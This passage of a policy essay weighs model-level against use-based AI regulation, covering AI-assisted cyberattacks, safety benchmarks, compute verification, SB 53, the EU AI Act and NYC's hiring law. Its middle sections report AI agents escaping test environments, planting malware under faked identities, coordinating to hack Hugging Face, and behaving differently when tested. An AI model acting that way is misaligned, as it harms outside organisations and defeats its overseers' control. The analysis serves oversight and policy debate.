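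Later attackers did better. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed a significant threshold. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the main case, in which the attackers' system worked fast but left obvious traces. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The overall success rate can't be inferred from these cases, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. In December, Microsoft described an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder reached subscriber records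 and planted hidden remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack itself |
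|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may come from companies and journalists looking harder. That does not so easily explain why the share of attacks that AI partly carried out itself grew from none in 2024 to 45% in 2026, although reporters may favour the most striking cases. The database grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed. For 170 of the 289, nobody has publicly named the model, so researchers cannot tell whether it had done well on AISI's ranges or was above anyone's compute threshold.

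The test results and the incidents are consistent. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded the earlier trend, and warned that AI's hacking abilities could create tangible risks for British organisations in the coming months. The most serious publicly reported attacks came that autumn. AISI's warning was about the direction of the whole field, so this is a reasonable success for testing even if the attackers used other models.

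Models have also done damage with no malicious person involved. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) covers a July disclosure, made a week after OpenAI revealed similar incidents. AISI and OpenAI disclosed more in August. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) mentions an agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website. These incidents did not depend on who had access to the model or wanted to misuse it, so an uplift trial, which measures what people gain from using a model, would not have predicted them.

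### What a safety score measures

Developers more often report benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored automatically. In a January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and that 68% test single exchanges instead of conversations. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity scale.

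Their main complaint is that a score can be several steps away from the harm it stands for. Halving a model's toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm to its users. They suggest a simple correction that multiplies the share of dangerous requests a model answers by how often people make such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

The table applies it to their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

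| Type of request | Requests per million | Refusal rate | Answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 95.1% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 80.6% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 84.8% | 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues report figures of about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these do not follow from their formula. The model refuses sexual requests somewhat more reliably than violent ones but answers nearly six times as many of them, because people make them much more often. The correction still leaves out severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily matter more than 9,000 about sex.

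A second example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for advice on mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as great, mostly because so many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A test of the models alone would have rated them about the same. The estimate relies on several assumed usage figures and on grades from another language model, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. It measures only exposure to poor answers, because the study did not follow the teenagers to see what happened to them.

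Yu and colleagues conclude that safety testing should shift from the model to the whole system, including users' behavior. They want testers to check scores against data from actual use and to do research with affected communities. This approach is right for harms that depend on who uses a model and how often. It is less urgent for the cyber ranges, where a single success is already a useful warning.

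Models often recognise that they are being tested, as AISI reported in December 2026, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### The reward for not looking

Most company frameworks require stronger safeguards only when tests find a dangerous ability. A developer that finds none can release its model as planned, so developers have a financial reason not to search very hard.

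Suppose, using invented figures, that if tests find a dangerous ability in a model, stronger safeguards and a delayed release will cost the company $50 million. Thorough tests have a 40% chance of finding such an ability, and superficial tests have a 10% chance. The expected cost of safeguards and delay is $20 million with thorough tests and $5 million with superficial ones. Superficial testing therefore saves the company $15 million on average, not counting the price of the tests. The company can weaken its tests without lying, by giving the model fewer tools or less time to work, or by choosing a baseline that makes the model's marginal risk look small.

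Companies also have reasons to test properly. A disaster would hurt their reputation and could lead to lawsuits, and many of their staff care about the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed embarrassing incidents in the summer of 2026. But these reasons are weakest for a company that is in financial trouble or behind its competitors.

Mandatory outside testing would remove most of a developer's reward for staying ignorant of what its model can do, because the developer would no longer decide whether to test. A compute threshold is a flawed measure of danger, but it helps here. If crossing 10^26 FLOP triggers the tests, a developer cannot avoid them by not knowing its model's capabilities. The tester also has to choose the methods and report the results. Brundage and colleagues found that when companies now let outsiders examine private information, the companies can substantially influence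 the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Mandatory tests that allowed the same influence would leave much of the incentive in place.

Deployers face the same temptation to avoid measuring harm. A benefits office that has to act only on discrimination it knows about is better off not comparing error rates for different groups of claimants. Requiring the comparison would remove that incentive too, which is a good argument for making such measurements compulsory in impact assessments.

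### Evidence that would connect tests to harm

Defenders of capability tests can point to cybersecurity, where tests showed a rapid rise in ability before the most serious reported attacks. In biology the record is mixed. Results from written tests raised early concern, which a laboratory trial later partly eased, but that trial is already out of date. Still, governments can't wait for an outbreak to find out how serious the risk is. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies but acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm.

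The critics are right that capability tests miss most other harms. Neither AISI's cyber ranges nor any of these biology trials could detect discrimination, a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, or a benefits office that ignores appeals. More capability testing would not change that because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, harm depends on the context in which a model is used. Even Jackson and colleagues' agenda for estimating risk excludes algorithmic bias and job losses.

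Better incident data would help with both kinds of harm. For cyberattacks, the most useful addition would be the name of the model used, which the company hosting it can sometimes work out from its logs. Reports would also need to include failed attacks, because successful attacks alone cannot show which defences work. For automated decisions, reports would need to record wrong refusals, how long each took to correct, and what the person lost as a result.

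Usage studies would supply the total number of conversations, which is needed to work out how common harmful ones are. A thousand harmful conversations in a month would be one in a thousand if people had a million conversations, but one in a million if they had a billion. Developers hold most of this information and could let independent researchers analyse it without revealing who the users were. Researchers studying dependence would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less, because lonely people may already be more likely to turn to chatbots.

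Audits after release would show whether earlier results still hold. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and they include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks to check. An auditor examining the developer could repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the tools people have since built around the model. Someone would also have to visit the benefits office, take a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, and have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the model's recommendations.

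## Which rules can be checked and enforced

Many defenders of model-level rules argue mainly that governments can police a few large developers but would struggle to police everyone who uses AI. To enforce a rule, though, a regulator has to find the people it applies to, measure whether they comply, penalise those who don't, and prevent some harm in the process. The enforcement record is short, but it already includes rules that failed at different steps.

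### Checking a compute total

The frontier laws rely on developers to calculate their own compute totals. A regulator that doubts a total could start with the developer's training logs, which record parameters, tokens and chip-hours. The total calculated from parameters and tokens should roughly match the one calculated from chip-hours. If one is 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other is 2 × 10^26, the developer would need to explain the difference. A developer could falsify both sets of figures, but many employees would have to keep it secret.

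Cloud companies' records provide a check that the developer does not control. Suppose they show that a customer rented 20,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Running constantly at their usual peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, the chips could have done at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of that peak, they would have done 6.8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. But an H100 is about twice as fast when it works with less precise, eight-bit numbers, as DeepSeek's chips did for much of V3's training. At 40% of that higher peak, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The regulator would need the logs as well as the rental records to tell which total is right.

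A cloud computing bill also does not show whether the chips were used to train a model, answer customers' queries or generate synthetic data. If a developer splits a training run across four cloud companies, each company sees only part of it.

Chip inventories are most useful for ruling out companies that have too few chips to reach a compute threshold. A company running 1,000 H100s day and night at 40% of their rated peak speed would take about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Chip makers' sales records could therefore give a regulator a short list of companies to question, though they would miss smuggled chips. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper, has proposed that chips also occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account.

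No current frontier AI law in Europe or the American states requires cloud companies or chip makers to hand over such records routinely. Outsiders have even less information. Given the typical error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates, the true figure behind an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26.

One remedy is the register proposed in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). Developers would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they used, how many parameters the model has, how they tested it and what they know about its risks, with penalties for fraud. Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in July 2023, with a threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. They chose that threshold because the government knew little about models above it, and they did not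 claim that danger began there. This reason is easier to defend than most reasons for a compute threshold, because it doesn't require predicting which models will be dangerous.

Compute can be checked in principle, within a margin of error, but in practice it mostly isn't. This has mattered less than one might expect, because nobody seriously doubts that the frontier laws apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. The disputes have been over what those laws require the companies to report.

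### The hack that California's law missed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or provide a required document, makes false statements, or breaks its own safety framework.

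The July hack of Hugging Face was an obvious occasion to use these powers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board during the evaluation, and 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Yet at a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

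The reason is in the statute, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour fits the fourth category. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it far from clear whether the hack was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. That uncertainty is a serious defect in a reporting rule, because the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

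California knew which company was responsible and had a penalty available, but its officials did not think there had been a violation. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to treat as serious any conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover another hack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that sabotaged safety research inside OpenAI, since no third party would be involved. In Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls it a mistake to have settled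 for a narrower law than SB 1047. Governor Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026).

SB 53 may have done more through its framework duty. Fortune (2026) reported that, less than a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Capability thresholds are meant to lead to this kind of response, and a large developer in California can now be sued for ignoring its own. But it is hard to say how much credit the law deserves, because OpenAI had a framework before the law existed and had just been through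 a very public embarrassment.

Outsiders can't yet judge from the state's own records either. Developers file their reports confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and increase the number of people able to check what companies tell it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems reasonable, provided the duty to report covers the incidents people most want to know about.

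### Bigger fines and a research exemption in Europe

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

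In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first real test of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

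The main difficulty is legal, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission has some grounds to argue that the exemption does not apply. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations, although their developers had meant to keep them in a sealed environment. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission about a very large model before training ends, so its drafters must have meant to cover some activity before release. But a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions has a strong reason to contest this in court,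 and the outcome is uncertain.

If the exemption holds, Europe will have much the same gap as California. This is partly because lawmakers did not follow the defenders' advice. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model used only inside the company that developed it could be riskier than a public one. The laws cover the right companies, but their duties apply mainly to released products and disasters that have already happened.

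### Two models withdrawn without a threshold

The fastest government action against a frontier model so far did not depend on compute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

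Defenders of model-level rules can fairly cite this episode. One company controlled both models and had not published their weights, so one order was enough to withdraw them from everybody. To get the same result by regulating uses, a government would have had to write to every customer.

The episode gives much less support to thresholds. No statute required Commerce to act when a model passed 10^26 operations or scored above some level on a test, and officials acted without either kind of threshold. They also left outsiders with no standard for checking the decision. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. If the models were dangerous on 12 June, someone should be able to explain what had changed by 1 July. A government can have a great deal of power over a developer without having a rule that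 anyone can comply with, and companies can't plan around an order if they have to guess the reasons for it.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied rule on the use of AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021. It applies to automated tools that substantially help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

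About five months later, 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

The researchers don't conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have hidden its audit somewhere on its website. It might also have decided that the law did not apply. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight it gives the score. The researchers coined the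 term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

The law also requires little of employers. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, anything below 0.80 warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but not to act on it. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to decide the law did not cover them, because publishing a low ratio could invite a federal discrimination case. The city itself can fine an employer at most $1,500 per violation per day, or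 $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year.

The state comptroller then reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's auditors phoned its hotline to make one, operators misdirected 75% of the calls and DCWP never received them. DCWP had also checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same 32.

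These results support the defenders' claim that use-based rules are hard to enforce, but some of the difficulty came from choices the city could have made differently. It let employers decide whether they were covered, set up no central register of audits, and gave rejected applicants no right to sue. *New Research*, published by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the 2024 study, adds that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them.

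The city has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. In that pay dispute, the city could compare the company's records with a legal minimum. The recovery suggests that the same agency can enforce a rule on how a business treats people if the rule is clear and the agency can get the data.

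### A birth date and an old law

Laws that never mention AI have sometimes worked better. In 2020, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a woman applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and its software rejected her at once. She applied again the next day, changing only her date of birth to appear younger, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC said the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

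Under the 1967 age discrimination law, the EEOC had to show that the company turned people away because of their age, and two nearly identical applications showed this. The agency did not need to decide whether the software counted as AI, how much weight it had in the decision or how many operations went into training it.

The case was unusually easy, though. *Null Compliance* notes that the software rejected every older applicant, whereas the typical dispute is about unequal rejection rates. If the software had only given older applicants somewhat lower scores, the second application might have failed too, and the woman would have had nothing to show the EEOC. Existing law works well against a crude filter that someone happens to catch. To find subtler bias, an agency needs access to employers' records before anyone complains. Local Law 144 was supposed to provide that access but largely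 did not.

### A few developers and very many deployers

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten companies at the American frontier. By comparison, more than six million American firms have employees. Suppose 5% of them, or 300,000, use software to make important decisions about people. An agency with 100 inspectors, each examining 20 firms a year, would need 150 years to examine them all. The same agency could assign ten inspectors to each of ten frontier developers.

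This is the defenders' strongest argument, and nothing in the record contradicts it. But the comparison overstates the gap in two ways.

An agency can enforce a rule without inspecting everyone. Tax authorities examine a small share of returns and rely on penalties to keep most other people honest. In New York, the risk of a penalty was too low to have that effect. If a bias audit costs an employer $20,000 (an invented figure) and the most it can lose is $547,500, skipping the audit saves money unless the chance of getting caught in a given year is above about 3.7%. Few employers would have put the chance that high, since the agency found one problem in two years of reviews.

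Deployers also tend to buy from the same suppliers. *Null Compliance* points out that most employers lease their tools from vendors, and that the city could regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. A state or federal law can reach many of those vendors, as Colorado's repealed act tried to. Inspectors could then test a popular hiring tool once instead of at every firm that uses it, although they would still need to visit some employers to see how much weight they give its score.

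Regulating only ten companies also creates problems. If the regulator misjudges one, the mistake affects a tenth of the industry. Each company can afford better lawyers than the regulator, and few people outside the companies have the expertise to check whether one has followed its safety framework.

### When the developer is out of reach

The comparison reverses for foreign models that anyone can download. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples.

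A model-level rule loses nearly all its advantages for these models. California's attorney general has little power over a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the state. The developer might not disclose its training compute, which may be below the threshold anyway, as it was for DeepSeek's R1. Export controls on chips can make its next model slower and more expensive to train, but they cannot affect a copy of a model already on an American server. Airbnb, by contrast, has its headquarters in San Francisco, where state inspectors can visit it.

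A use-based rule works equally well whether the model came from Hangzhou or San Francisco. If the law requires a landlord to explain why its software rejected a tenant, the landlord must do so or stop using the software.

Model-level rules can be easier to enforce if they also apply to buyers. Hadfield wants to make it illegal for businesses to buy or use an unregistered frontier model, much as it is illegal for American employers to hire someone without checking that the person is authorised to work. A foreign developer would then have to register or lose its American business customers. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration, which would make it illegal for businesses to keep using it. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product in the EU takes on the provider's duties if the model's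 developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market.

Hadfield's scheme gives the regulator many more businesses to watch but requires very little of each. Looking up a registration number takes a minute, whereas assessing a tool for bias takes weeks. She admits that some questions are open, including how the check should work when a business runs a downloaded model on its own machines instead of calling a service over the internet. Schemes of this kind also do little about criminals, who will not consult the register. When an open model can help with a serious attack, the regulator cannot easily reach either the developer abroad or the dangerous user at home, so the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as fixing software flaws faster, matter most.

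The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would restrict who may use a model and where. They were mainly worried about the developers, but they proposed regulating the deployers because those were the parties they could enforce rules against.

### Easy to check and beside the point

A rule can be easy to enforce and still achieve nothing. A law requiring every frontier developer to publish its training compute each January would apply to a handful of companies, set a clear deadline and cause almost no disputes. But it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents or helped anyone rejected by hiring software.

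Conversely, a rule that many people break can still do a lot of good. Suppose every developer obeys a rule that prevents 2% of the harm legislators care about, while only 40% of deployers obey another rule that would prevent half the harm if they all did. If the deployers are of similar size, the second rule prevents 20% of the harm, ten times as much as the first. These figures are invented, and the comparison could easily reverse for a rule against an engineered pandemic, since preventing 2% of that risk could be worth more than any hiring law. But an argument that compares only compliance rates leaves out how much harm each rule prevents when followed, which matters more.

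Enforceability also depends on how legislators write a rule. "Treat claimants fairly" is almost impossible to check, but an inspector can easily check "phone the claimant before stopping a payment, and keep a record of the call" by pulling 50 files and looking for a call record in each. The benefits office might still make the calls badly. Among rules for models, "manage catastrophic risk" is equally vague. SB 53 makes it checkable by requiring each company to write down what it will do, though a company can then reduce its legal risk by promising less.

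### What would settle the dispute

The table compares the five cases. Its last column matters most, and the least is known about it.

| Rule | Finding the party | Measuring compliance | Penalty | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Easy | Hugging Face hack fell outside the reporting duty, in the state's view | Up to $1 million per violation | Unknown; OpenAI's pause on Astra is suggestive |
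| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Easy for companies that sell in the EU | Commission still assessing replies; research exemption in dispute | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million | Unknown |
| June 2026 export controls | Easy | No public standard | Withdrawal of two models for 19 days | Unknown |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hard, because employers judge whether it applies | City found one problem where the comptroller found at least 17 | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Unknown |
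| Age discrimination law, iTutorGroup | Easy once an applicant complained | Two near-identical applications | $365,000 settlement | Compensation for rejected applicants; wider effect unknown |

Researchers could fill in the New York row fairly soon. The city could choose 200 employers at random and use its powers to find out which have a covered tool and which of those have an audit. That would give the non-compliance rate, which the students could not measure. To find out whether the law reduces discrimination, researchers could send employers in New York City and nearby New Jersey pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. If the gap in responses narrows in the city as enforcement gets tougher, but not in New Jersey, the law is probably reducing discrimination.

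The model-level rows are harder to evaluate because the disasters these laws aim to prevent are rare. The same few developers also fall under all of the laws, so there is no group of unaffected frontier companies to compare them with. The next best option is to count near misses. Each time a model gets out of a test environment or attacks an outside system, somebody should record who noticed first, how many days passed before a regulator knew, what the developer changed, and whether the same failure happened again. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, and in the state's view no law required anyone to tell the regulator.

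A few years of such records would allow a comparison. Defenders would have good evidence for their claim if regulators learned of most serious incidents from the developers, fixes followed within weeks, and repeat failures became rare even as models grew more capable. Their case would be much weaker if victims and journalists kept finding out first, or if incidents increasingly involved foreign open models that developer-level rules could not reach. Critics would need to show that random inspections and clear duties can raise compliance among ordinary employers from 5% to about 80%, at a cost that a city or state would be willing to pay.
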